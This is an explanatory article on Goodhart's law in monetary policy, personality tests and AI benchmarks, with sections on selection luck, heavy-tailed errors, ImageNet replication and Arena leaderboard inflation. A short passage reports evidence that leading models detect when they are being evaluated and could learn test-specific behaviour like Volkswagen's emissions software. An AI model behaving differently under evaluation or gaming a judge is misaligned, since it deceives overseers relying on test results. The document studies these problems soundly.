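# Goodhart's law in measures of AI capability and human character

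## What Goodhart's law says about tests of ability and character

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number loses some of its value as evidence once people have a reason to push it up. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975 about monetary policy. People now apply it to hospital waiting times, university audits, school examinations and tests of artificial intelligence (AI). Tests are especially vulnerable because a test score always stands in for something nobody can observe directly.

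HumanEval, a simple example from AI, is a set of 164 short programming problems that OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published in 2021. An AI model receives a description of what a small piece of code should do and writes the code. A program then runs that code on a handful of checks, and the model's score is the percentage of problems on which it passes them all. (The best models now solve nearly all of the problems, so HumanEval no longer separates them, which testers call saturation.) People care about the score mainly as evidence of coding ability, but a model can also pass for other reasons, such as having the solutions in its training text.

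Questionnaires about character have the same structure. The HEXACO-60, by the psychologists Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee, consists of sixty statements about oneself, ten of which concern a trait they call honesty-humility. The respondent marks each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the scorer averages the answers after reversing those for statements where agreement counts against the trait. One of the ten statements is that the respondent wouldn't use flattery to get a raise. Both an honest person who dislikes flattery and a flatterer filling in the form for a prospective employer will mark 5.

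### Measures, targets and constructs

Psychologists use the word "construct" for the quality a test is meant to measure. The construct is coding ability for HumanEval and honesty-humility for those ten statements. The measure is the number that stands for the construct, which is a percentage for HumanEval and an average for the ten statements. A measure becomes a target when somebody gains by raising it. The EA Forum's *Goodhart's Law* gives the example of a university that promotes researchers according to how many papers they publish. The count may have been a fair sign of how much research somebody did before promotions depended on it, but now a researcher can get promoted by splitting one paper into three.

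A test is reliable if it gives about the same score when the same person takes it twice and nothing relevant has changed in between. Its construct validity is the degree to which one can read the score as a measure of the ability or trait it is meant to test. A test of writing ability that counted words typed per minute would be very reliable, but it would measure typing speed. Goodhart's law threatens validity and can leave reliability unchanged. A pupil who has memorised the answers will score high each time they take the test, so consistency statistics alone will not reveal that the score no longer measures what it used to.

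### Where the law comes from

In the late 1960s, economists at the Bank of England looked for a stable relationship between the amount of money in the economy and national income, and thought they had found one. According to Needham in *The 1981 Budget*, an internal group at the Bank reported in 1970 that the demand for money was steady and predictable enough to guide policy. Goodhart was the report's principal author. The next year the government abolished its ceilings on bank lending and relied on interest rates to control the growth of broad money (M3), which is roughly cash plus bank deposits.

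For the financial year 1972/73, the Bank's equations implied that M3 would have to grow by 20% to accommodate the government's plans for economic growth. Officials turned that forecast into an unpublished target, but M3 grew by 27%. The next year's target, also unpublished, was no more than 15%, but M3 grew by 25%.

The Bank of England's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974) reported that holdings of M3 had grown persistently faster than the equations predicted, and attributed this to changes in how banks behaved after the 1971 reform. The equations for narrow money, M1 (roughly cash and current accounts), had gone significantly wrong in only a few quarters. The M1 result is the most telling because it covers the same years and M1 was not the target. According to Needham, M1's relationship with national income survived the upheavals of the 1970s, while M3's relationship with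 inflation did not. That is one comparison in one country, and Needham also blames the prime minister, Edward Heath, for resisting the higher interest rates that might have held M3 down. But Goodhart recalled, in a first-person account reproduced in Central Bank Online's *Goodhart's law* (2018), that in most countries the breakdown was particularly marked for whichever kind of money the authorities had chosen to target.

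Goodhart stated his law at a conference in Sydney in 1975: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." By his own account, it was a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He seems a little rueful about its success. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him as saying that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious academic articles.

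The officials of 1972 missed their target, but people who cite the law today usually have in mind a target that somebody hits without achieving its purpose. That soon happened in British monetary policy too. From 1974 a new Chancellor, Denis Healey, aimed to keep M3 from growing faster than national income in money terms. Inflation raises national income in money terms, so high inflation made his objective easy to meet. In 1975/76 M3 grew by 9% and money income by 26%. Needham points out that if the government had brought inflation down as planned, it would almost certainly have breached its monetary objective.

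The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 2011), a reprint of a 1970s paper on how governments evaluate their own programmes. The more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, he argued, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second half of Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart, who described a relationship that stops holding. Campbell thought that the activity itself could also get worse, so that a school might end up with both misleading test scores and poorer teaching. He noted similar biases in course tests and entrance examinations, in a remark reproduced by EPFL, the Swiss technical university. Opponents of school testing often cite him for this reason. The Fordham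 Institute's *Trust but verify* objects that they leave out half of his position, since Campbell regarded measurement as essential and thought that people could limit the distortion.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." It appears in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her critique of the auditing of British universities. She was drawing on Keith Hoskin, who had written a year earlier that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern gave the example of an examination, which distinguishes less well between students once everyone expects to get a 2.1, the second-highest class of British degree.

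Jeff Rodamar argued in 2018 that Campbell has a better claim than Goodhart to having come first, because versions of Campbell's law go back to 1969. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, also puts Campbell first, and adds that the two men noticed the problem independently.

Strathern's wording is catchier than Goodhart's and makes a stronger claim. Goodhart wrote "tend to collapse", which allows for a relationship that weakens but remains useful, or one that holds up because the pressure on it is mild. Strathern's sentence, read literally, rules out both possibilities.

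The weaker claim is easier to defend, and some of Goodhart's own later work shows why. *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models people who alter their data, at a cost, because a formula will use it to make predictions about them. Suppose a lender's formula gives some fact about an applicant a weight of b, and that altering the fact by an amount x costs the applicant cx²/2. The applicant gains bx from the alteration, so the best choice is x = b/c, which inflates the prediction by b²/c. Adding this up over all the facts in the formula gives a total error proportional to the sum of the squared weights. That error is finite, so gaming does not automatically make the formula worthless. A lender who anticipates the error can reduce it by shrinking the weights, as a standard statistical method called ridge regression does. This result depends on the assumed costs,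 and ridge regression is the wrong correction if the cost depends on the percentage by which people alter a fact. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes recent attempts to separate the cases where optimising a measure helps the underlying goal from those where it does harm.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

People gaming a measure, the usual explanation of Goodhart's law, accounts for only some of the cases. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as occurring when the statistical relationship between a goal and the measure that stands for it collapses under optimisation. They distinguish four ways this can happen.

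Regressional Goodhart can occur without any misbehaviour. An examination mark reflects both ability and luck, and whoever picks the highest marks picks for both. The winners of a scholarship examination will therefore be somewhat less able, on average, than their marks suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable for any inexact measure. Some of what Goodhart saw in the 1970s may have been of this kind. By his account, each country tended to target whichever kind of money had shown the most stable relationship with income, and a measure picked for its excellent record probably owes some of that record to luck. This would explain why the chosen measures disappointed, but not why M3 ended up doing worse than M1.

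In extremal Goodhart, a measure works over the ordinary range and fails beyond it. For example, if a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its limit, its readings will predict damage well in ordinary weather but poorly in a hurricane. Anyone who selects for higher and higher values of a measure will eventually reach a range where nobody has checked what the values mean.

Causal Goodhart arises when the person who relies on the measure intervenes in a way that changes how the measure and the goal are connected. Suppose the same pupils tend to do well on two school tests, partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills the whole class in test-taking, marks may rise on both tests, but the pupils will differ less in this skill, so marks on one test will predict marks on the other less well. The teacher has not cheated, and the class may even be better off. The British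 money targets seem to fit this type best, since the authorities' own reform changed how the banks behaved and, with it, the relationship that the Bank had estimated.

In adversarial Goodhart, the familiar kind, someone with different aims manipulates the measure to serve them. *Goodhart's Law or duck shoving* (Young, 2025) describes a surgical department with a six-month limit on waiting times. When patients reach the limit, the department sends them back to the specialist for reassessment, which restarts the clock. This makes the statistics look great, although the patients still need their operations. Goodhart observed, in the account that Central Bank Online reproduces, that authorities who notice manipulation may let it pass so that they can claim success.

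The four categories often occur together, and the same act can belong to different ones depending on who does it. For example, changing exam marks is causal Goodhart when the teacher who does it also set the goals, but adversarial Goodhart when the teacher does it because a school authority pays by results. The categories are useful mainly because the remedies differ. A longer examination will narrow the regressional gap by reducing the effect of luck, but it won't stop a teacher from changing the marks.

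### Who knows the test

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developer first adjusts those numbers to make the model better at predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. Further training rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that pass automatic checks. The developer then runs the model on benchmarks such as HumanEval, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A program, a person or another model marks the answers. Customers and investors read public leaderboards that rank models by the results. Developers also run benchmarks during development to help them choose between versions.

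A person who takes a test usually knows what it is for. She can cram, understate how often she flatters people, or decide that she doesn't care. When a model is tested, the developer is the one who knows the test and wants a high score, and the developer chooses the training text, the rewards and the version to release. A benchmark can therefore shape a model that contains no information about the benchmark, if the developer keeps the version that scores best.

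Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* makes the more dramatic claim that benchmarks feed directly into the rewards that shape a model, and that models adapt to an evaluation while it is still under way. This exaggerates what happens in ordinary testing. A model's weights stay fixed during a normal benchmark run, and any adaptation has to wait for another round of training, whose contents the developer decides. But the essay is right that models adapt to a test once it, or something close to it, becomes part of the rewards. To raise marks by exploiting an examination, a school needs teachers who study it, find a way to exploit it and persuade the pupils to go along, and people often ignore even obvious ways to raise a score. Training needs none of these steps, because it strengthens whatever raised the reward, whether or not anybody intended or noticed it.

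The contrast between people and models is also less sharp than it was. Issues in Science and Technology reports direct evidence that leading models can detect that they are being evaluated and what the evaluation is for. It compares the danger with the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the company's software detected emissions tests and changed how the cars ran during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model could learn similar behavior in training without anyone intending it. Its answers to questions about honesty would then be open to the same doubt as a job applicant's.

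## Why the highest scores overstate what they measure

In the regressional form of Goodhart's law, selecting for high scores also selects for luck, even when nobody cheats. Manheim and Garrabrant write this as M = G + error, where M is the measure and G is the true value of whatever the test is for. The error is everything else that affects the score, such as a good night's sleep or a lucky choice of questions.

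The highest scores tend to overstate ability even when errors average zero and a candidate of any given ability is as likely to score too high as too low. An employer or a customer has to infer ability from the score, and moderately able candidates greatly outnumber brilliant ones. A brilliant score is therefore more likely to come from a fairly able person on a good day than from an even more brilliant person on a bad day.

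### How much of a high score is luck

Suppose that G and the error are independent and that both follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Measure everything from the average, so that an average candidate has G = 0. The best guess at the G of a candidate who scored M is then some fraction k of M. The right k leaves a mistake, G − kM, that is uncorrelated with M, because otherwise the score would still contain information that could improve the guess. The covariance between G − kM and M is Var(G) − k × (Var(G) + Var(error)), where Var stands for variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Setting this to zero gives k, and so

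expected G = M × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)).

With normal distributions, a mistake in the guess that is uncorrelated with M is also independent of M, so the guess is right on average at every score. The fraction in the formula is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates, and it equals ρ², the square of the correlation between M and G.

Now let G and the error each have a variance of 1, so that luck matters exactly as much as ability. The fraction is 1/2. Scores have a variance of 2, and a candidate needs about 3.29 to reach the top 1%. The candidates who get there average about 3.77 on M and only about 1.88 on G. If they took a second test with fresh luck, they would average about 1.88 on that one, without having got any worse. (A lasting error, such as a knack for multiple-choice questions, would carry over to the second test.)

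The noisy score is still useful. Selecting the top 1% directly on G would give an average G of 2.67, so selecting on M achieves about 70% of the possible gain. Selecting only the top 0.1% on M raises the average G further, to 2.38, but the average M is then 4.76, so the overstatement grows from 1.88 to 2.38.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to choosing the best of N candidates. For large N, the winner's expected lead over the average grows roughly like √(2 ln N), so squaring the number of candidates multiplies the lead by only about 1.4. A fixed share of that lead, ρ², is real regardless of N. The paper calls the rest "pure gaming", though it is luck and not the result of deliberate gaming.

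### When further selection stops helping

These results depend heavily on the bell curve, which makes extreme errors extremely rare. Suppose a thousand candidates take the test in the example above, and a clerical error adds 20 points to the scores of five of them at random. Those five will get the highest scores. The top 100 scorers now average about 1.2 on G and the top 30 about 1.4, so being more selective helps at first. But the top 10 average only about 1.0, and the top 5 can be expected to average 0, the same as five candidates picked at random.

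The slip gives the error a heavy tail, which means that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). Suppose the error is independent of G. If its tail is sufficiently heavier than G's, the average G of those who pass falls back to the overall average as the pass mark rises without limit, because an enormous score nearly always comes from an enormous error. If the error has a light enough tail and G has no upper limit, the average G of those who pass grows without limit instead.

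Even a very small error can cause this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider a G spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an error that follows a power law, a standard heavy-tailed distribution. In one example, the error's standard deviation is only 1/256 of G's, which puts the correlation between M and G above 0.9999. Even so, as selection tightens, the average G rises to a peak and then drops sharply to where it began. Their rough rule for errors of this kind implies that, at a correlation of 0.9, selecting anything narrower than the top 49% can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

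Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of G. They classify cases by what happens to G as the pass mark on M rises. In the benign regime, M gradually loses its power to rank the candidates who pass, but their average G keeps climbing towards its maximum, so further selection helps. The bell-curve example is benign. In the weak regime, the average G stays below some ceiling short of its maximum. Further selection eventually does nothing useful and may undo earlier gains, as it does after the clerical slip. In the strong regime, the average G heads for its minimum, and further selection does harm. (El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "weak" and "strong" for whether the correlation among top scorers falls to zero or below it, so some of their strong cases are weak in the newer sense.)

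The strong regime requires the error to depend on G. If the two are independent, a higher G can only improve a candidate's chance of passing, so selecting on M can't do worse than picking at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi produce the strong regime by giving the candidates with the lowest G the highest chance of an enormous error, so a very high score is a sign of a very low G.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case where optimising the measure goes badly wrong. People choose a recommendation algorithm by estimating how much it will satisfy a user, but they underestimate how far its recommendations will shift the user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, estimated and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8. The version with the highest estimate scores 986 on true satisfaction, while the best version scores 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn that such a simple model is not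 compelling evidence about real systems.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the strong regime is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI under strong optimisation, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. They support the first claim by pointing to how narrow the conditions for a better outcome are, without measuring any actual errors. The second claim is easier to accept, because the shape of a tail depends on events too rare to show up in ordinary data. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score another model's answers during training, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but Kwa and colleagues expect that real errors are not independent of true quality, and they think future reward models could have heavier tails.

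### Choosing a model and choosing an employee

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the winning scores on AI leaderboards is due to luck. They drew random samples of a benchmark's tasks, re-ranked all the models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on that sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled this excess down to allow for the smaller samples.

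One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software engineering tasks from 12 code repositories. In a February 2026 snapshot of 173 entries, two tied for the lead at 79.2%, and the estimated overstatement was 0.9 percentage points. The sampling error of a score averaged over 500 tasks is nearly normally distributed, so choosing the entry with the highest score should do little harm.

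But the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. In the resampling, each of the joint leaders came first only about 30% of the time, and the third-place entry did so 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 entries in a leading group whose order could not be determined from the benchmark.

Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated overstatement ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeded 3 points on both benchmarks with only 50 tasks. As a check, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The winner's score was off by 2.38 points on average, and their correction reduced the average error to 0.73.

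Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many tasks. Keeping the tasks secret does not help, because the overstatement comes from luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. A developer who tests several private versions and publishes the best one adds a further round of selection. All these estimates leave out errors such as leaked answers, which could be much larger. Adding tasks would not average those errors away if the answers to the new tasks leaked too.

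There is much more error when an employer hires the top scorer on an integrity test, a questionnaire meant to predict misconduct such as theft and absenteeism. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* pooled 665 correlations and described the tests' predictive power as substantial. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, an updated analysis by Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, found that the tests' predictive power depends on where the data on misconduct come from. The correlation was 0.42 when employees reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when the data came from employee records and 0.11 when other people reported it.

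The value of a top score depends heavily on the correlation between scores and conduct. Applicants in the top 1% average about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean score. If scores and conduct are jointly normal, a correlation of 0.15 means that these applicants' expected conduct is only 0.4 standard deviations better than average. A correlation of 0.42 would make it 1.1. The higher figure may be too high, since people who shade the truth on the test may do so again when asked about stealing. Records can make the correlation look too low, because they miss misconduct that nobody caught.

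Errors on an integrity test could easily depend on G, in this case the applicant's honesty, because dishonest applicants have more to hide and fewer scruples about hiding it. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula for normal distributions, selection backfires only when each point of honesty an applicant lacks adds more than one point of exaggeration to the score, so that less honest applicants score higher on average. The correlations with records suggest that selection usually helps a little, but they are much weaker evidence about the very highest scores, which may belong to very honest people or to skilled liars.

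### The ImageNet replication

Years of competition over one benchmark might therefore fill the top of its leaderboard with lucky or over-tuned models. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, offered a good test of this because researchers had spent almost a decade developing models against the same test images. A model's score was the percentage of those images it labelled correctly.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a test of 10,000 new images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and recruited crowd workers to check the labels, as the makers of ImageNet had done.

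Accuracy on the new test was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The model that had led the old test with 82.9% got 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line predicted the new scores well: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points. Because the slope is above 1, each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. If later models had improved mainly by fitting quirks of the old images, their gains should have shrunk on the new test.

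The selection formula helps explain why the order held. With 10,000 images, sampling luck moves a score by about one point either way, while the models' original scores ranged from 21% to 83%. Nearly all the variation therefore came from real differences between the models, so ρ² was close to 1. Models with close scores did change places. The original leader fell to third, and the model originally in fourth place, only 0.4 points behind, came first.

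Recht and colleagues attributed the lower scores mainly to slightly harder photographs. They had recorded the share of crowd workers who agreed that each photograph matched its label. When they built another test from the photographs with the most agreement, average accuracy was 2.1 points above the original instead of 11.8 below it. All the photographs in both versions had correct labels.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) then found that the replication had a regressional problem of its own. Recht and colleagues had tried to match the new photographs to the old ones on agreement, but estimated it from only about ten workers per photograph. The new candidates came from a pool with generally lower agreement, so their high estimates were more likely to be too high by chance.

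Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. After ten flips of each, a few fair coins will have landed heads every time and look like perfect matches. When they measured again with 40 workers per photograph, agreement averaged 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Their correction left only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

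The replication is therefore good evidence of how the models rank but poor evidence of how accurate any of them was, because accuracy depends on which photographs one regards as typical, and reasonable choices moved it by 14 points. Recht and colleagues also could not rule out that reusing the old test had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would have left both the ranking and the slope unchanged.

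### Hardt's defence of rankings

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks in general. He accepts nearly all of the critics' points, including that benchmarks invite gaming, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that shares its title with his 2025 book. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test sets away, but they put them on the internet. Competition on ImageNet still drove improvements for nearly a decade.

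Hardt's explanation is that model rankings carry over from one dataset to another even though accuracies do not. The order of popular models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, largely agrees with their order on ImageNet. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, matching ImageNet in size but otherwise making it as different as they could. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order. That would be unlikely if they had won by exploiting peculiarities of the ImageNet test.

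Whether a ranking is enough depends on the decision. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo compares a benchmark to "a bad thermometer and a good compass". A developer choosing between two versions of a model mostly needs to know which is better, but a regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how good it is, because the best of several models may still be unsafe. Koyejo also cautions that the ImageNet result shows only that rankings can stay the same on a harder test, not that they always will.

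Hardt does not think the stability of the ImageNet years extends to today's language models. Developers train them on different and often undisclosed collections of text, so a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better for the test. He would tune all the models on the same task data before comparing them. Many current benchmarks also combine scores from numerous tasks, and adding weak models to some of these benchmarks can change the order of the leaders. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) presents him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

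The direct evidence on language models is mixed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models largely kept their rankings when benchmark questions were reworded, although the results suggested that the original scores may overstate the models' abilities. That resembles the ImageNet pattern, but rewording a question is a milder change than writing a new one.

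*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) tests models on new problems designed to resemble those in GSM8k, a popular arithmetic benchmark. Accuracy was up to 8% lower than on GSM8k for some models, and several model families did consistently worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no such effect. Unequal drops like these can reverse the ranking of two models from different families.

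Even without such differences in preparation, the ImageNet result would be weak evidence that one leading model is better than another, because it covered models whose scores differed by as much as 60 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two models were tied and the third was 0.4 points behind.

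## How choosing which results to report inflates AI rankings

Xu and colleagues could estimate how lucky the leaders on SWE-bench Verified were because they could see all 173 entries. Outsiders can't do this when a company privately tests many versions of a model and publishes only one version's score. The best-documented case comes from Arena, a website where the public votes on which of two AI models gave the better answer.

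### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names.

A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that happened to face strong opponents. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and games. It gives each AI model i a strength π_i and assumes that

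probability that i beats j = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

A computer then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. Arena reports them on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. A model with ten times the strength of another scores 400 points higher, and a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. The method can compare two models even if they were never matched directly. If model A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, then A should beat C four times as often as it loses.

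This kind of inference works only if the contests are of the same kind. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at both chess and tennis, we learn something about how Tom would do against Ronald at chess but nothing about how he would do at tennis. Arena's contests change because people's questions change. Singh and colleagues found that the share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. They also found that Arena had almost stopped showing voters 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 models as retired. A retired model's rating reflects the questions people asked while it was being shown. In their simulation of four models with gradually changing questions, retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

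### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Singh and colleagues drew on about 2 million votes on models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a company could enter several unnamed versions of a model at once, see their ratings in private, and publish only the one it preferred. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on a leaderboard for questions about images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard between January and March, while academic laboratories had none.

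Suppose Meta's 27 versions were all equally good, and each rating had a standard error of 10 points because the number of votes was limited. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the top version's rating would be about 20 points too high. In the selection formula, this means none of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between versions, and the top version's whole lead is due to chance.

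A standard error of 10 rating points is realistic. After n votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of the win rate is 50/√n percentage points, and each percentage point equals about 7 rating points. The standard error is therefore about 10 rating points after 1,200 votes, and Arena lists a model after as few as 1,000. The table shows how much the highest measured rating among several equally good versions should exceed their true rating.

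| Versions tested | 1,200 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 15 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 20 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 22 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They acknowledge that several of them work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena. They entered two copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena that the copies were identical. One got a rating of 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between.

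Arena replied that the two ratings had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, because identical copies with margins that wide would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But it is a weak defence, since a company that enters several copies and publishes the highest rating benefits from this noise.

Arena's argument about the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues report that testing 20 versions in their simulation raises the best rating by about 50 points, but elsewhere in the paper they report that testing 10 raises it by about 100. Arena objected that these figures depend on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary, and estimated the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the 14 points in the table. A 50-point gain from 20 versions would require the ratings to have a standard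 deviation of about 27, far more than chance in the voting would produce after 1,000 votes. Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from assumed differences in how much voters really like the versions.

New votes also reduce the overstatement due to luck. If a version is selected based on 1,200 votes and collects 2,000 more after release, the original votes make up three eighths of the total, so an overstatement of 20 points shrinks to 7.5.

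Choosing the best of several private versions inflates a score less on a benchmark with fixed questions, because questions that happen to suit one version will probably suit the others too. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated how large a lead must be to remain convincing if the developer had tested a given number of hidden versions. In their examples, 27 related versions required the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the versions' scores were correlated. Versions tested on Arena face different questions and voters, so luck should affect their scores more independently.

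That correlation is hard to know, even with the data. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, it was 0.90 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks but 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores, which is the kind of score the leaderboard uses. The smaller benchmark had under 9% of the questions but produced about 91% of the sampling noise in the average.

Yang and Chen also checked 394 leads between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that anyone can download. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to be statistically convincing even if the developer had tested nothing else, so hidden versions hardly matter for those pairs. They do matter for some of the other three. For example, the third-place model's lead over its neighbour lost its statistical support once Yang and Chen assumed three hidden versions.

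### Llama 4 and the tastes of voters

Companies rarely test identical copies. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between, and luck alone would rarely produce a gap that wide. More votes probably would not remove the gap, because voters apparently did prefer one version. Whether the preferred version's rating is too high depends on what it is meant to measure. The rating may be a good measure of what Arena's voters like but a poor measure of how often the model is right.

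Two versions of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, ranked far apart on Arena. In its announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which put it second on the leaderboard. Meta released a different version to the public, and that version came 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

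Choosing the luckiest of 27 versions is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 places. Models in the Cohere trials were roughly four rating points apart on average, so a 20-point gain would raise a model about five places if models near the top were spaced as closely. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to please human voters. The Decoder adds that rank can mislead here because the differences in score between models were often small, and some older models ranked above widely used newer ones.

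Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed the uneven quality users reported to early problems at the services running the model, and denied that Meta had trained on test sets. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Both men could be right, because a company can pick the version that suits each test without training any of them on the answers. Maverick was still a decent model. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* places it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release.

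Arena had already built a partial correction for style. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, describe how it works. The ordinary calculation predicts each vote from the difference between the two models' ratings. The corrected one adds terms for differences in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists:

log-odds that A wins = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

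Here β is a model's strength on a logarithmic scale, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the weight voters seem to give that difference. For length, z is the difference divided by the combined length, so a gap of 20 words counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 words than between answers of 20 and 40. If long answers tend to win whichever model writes them, γ₁, the weight on length, accounts for that advantage, and the ratings of models that write long answers fall.

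Length mattered far more than the other three features. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, fell below most of the leading models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues caution that the analysis is observational. Some answers are longer because they show their working, and the correction may penalise a model for that.

Style control can also miss aspects of style, such as emoticons and a friendly tone, which are not among the four features it adjusts for. The experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth under style control, which suggests that length and formatting explain only a small part of the gap between it and the released version. Some of the experimental version's answers may also have been better.

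### Votes as training material

A company that enters many versions also receives more of users' questions and votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single model from either company took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from Reka, a small startup. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of them.

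Old questions are useful because many are asked again. About 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

To test how much training on Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. An OpenAI model then compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions collected from Arena users. The copy trained with no Arena data won 23.5% of the time, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%.

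Singh and colleagues describe this as a relative gain of 112%. Arena objected that the gain is not evidence about Arena itself, where humans vote. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its results had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models may weaken once developers train a model for the test. A model could have learned to write answers that ArenaHard's AI judge rates more highly than people would.

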